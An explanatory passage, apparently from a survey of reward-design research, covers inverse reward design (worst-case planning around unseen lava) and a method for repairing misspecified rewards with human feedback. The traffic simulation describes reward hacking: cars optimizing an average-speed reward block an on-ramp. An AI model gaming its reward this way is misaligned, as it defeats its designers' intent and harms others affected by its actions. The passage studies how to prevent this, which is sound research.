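Suppose a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and forgets about lava. The robot never meets lava in training, so the lava count in φ is zero and the written reward gives no evidence about the true weight on lava. If lava penalties of 0 and 4 were equally likely before we considered the written reward, they remain equally likely afterward.

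The robot must now choose between a direct five-step route that crosses one lava square and a safe eight-step detour. At a cost of 1 per step, the detour costs 8, and the direct route costs 5 or 9, depending on the cost of the lava square. A planner that averages over the possibilities calculates a cost of 7 for the direct route and takes it. A planner that assumes the worst calculates a cost of 9 for the direct route and takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the inference with planning for the worst of a sample of likely rewards.

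The tests used simulated maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered about 5% of each test map. The cautious planner entered lava less often than a planner that optimized the reward exactly as written. This also held when the robot had only 50 raw measurements for each square and no label for lava. All the methods did worse when the designer's reward depended on a terrain classifier, because the classifier could misclassify lava as the target.

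A robot that plans for the worst also avoids unfamiliar things that might be good, such as a pot of gold. The inference requires solving additional planning problems, which is slow in large environments. It also requires that some weighting of the features can express the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used simulated designers. They suggest that robots could ask the designer follow-up questions instead of avoiding whatever is new.

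*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* develops the idea of asking people, and drops the assumption that the written reward works well in training. In its traffic simulation, a reward for average speed leads self-driving cars to block a motorway's on-ramp, which stops other cars from merging and slowing the traffic. Inverse reward design would treat this blocking as evidence of what the designer wanted.

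The repair method compares runs by an agent trained on the current reward with runs by a reference controller, such as one that imitates human drivers. It then trains a correction to add to the written reward, and repeats. Two penalties keep the correction small. The first applies to any change in either run's score when the written reward already ranks the pair correctly. The second applies to changes in the better run's score when the written reward ranks the pair wrongly.

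For example, suppose the written reward gives run A 10 points and run B 6, but people prefer B. Training could raise B's score or lower A's, and the penalty favours lowering A's. This suits written rewards whose mistake is giving too many points to bad behaviour. The penalties weaken over successive rounds, so enough feedback can still override them.

In all four of the paper's simulations, removing the penalties made results worse and less stable, so staying close to the written reward improved performance in these tests. But the feedback came from a program that knew the true reward, and the agents learned without an explicit planner.

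Hirt and colleagues' learned term has no such penalty on its size, but engineers could add one to a planner's cost. For the cart whose weight w on distance rose from 1 to 4/3, adding a penalty of 0.1(w − 1)² to the training signal stops the rise at about 1.21. Starting from x = 1, the penalty raises the true cost from 0.5 to 0.5025. If the engineers later correct the model but keep the learned weight, the true cost is 0.5045 with the penalty and 0.5102 without it, so the penalty helps here only if they make that correction.
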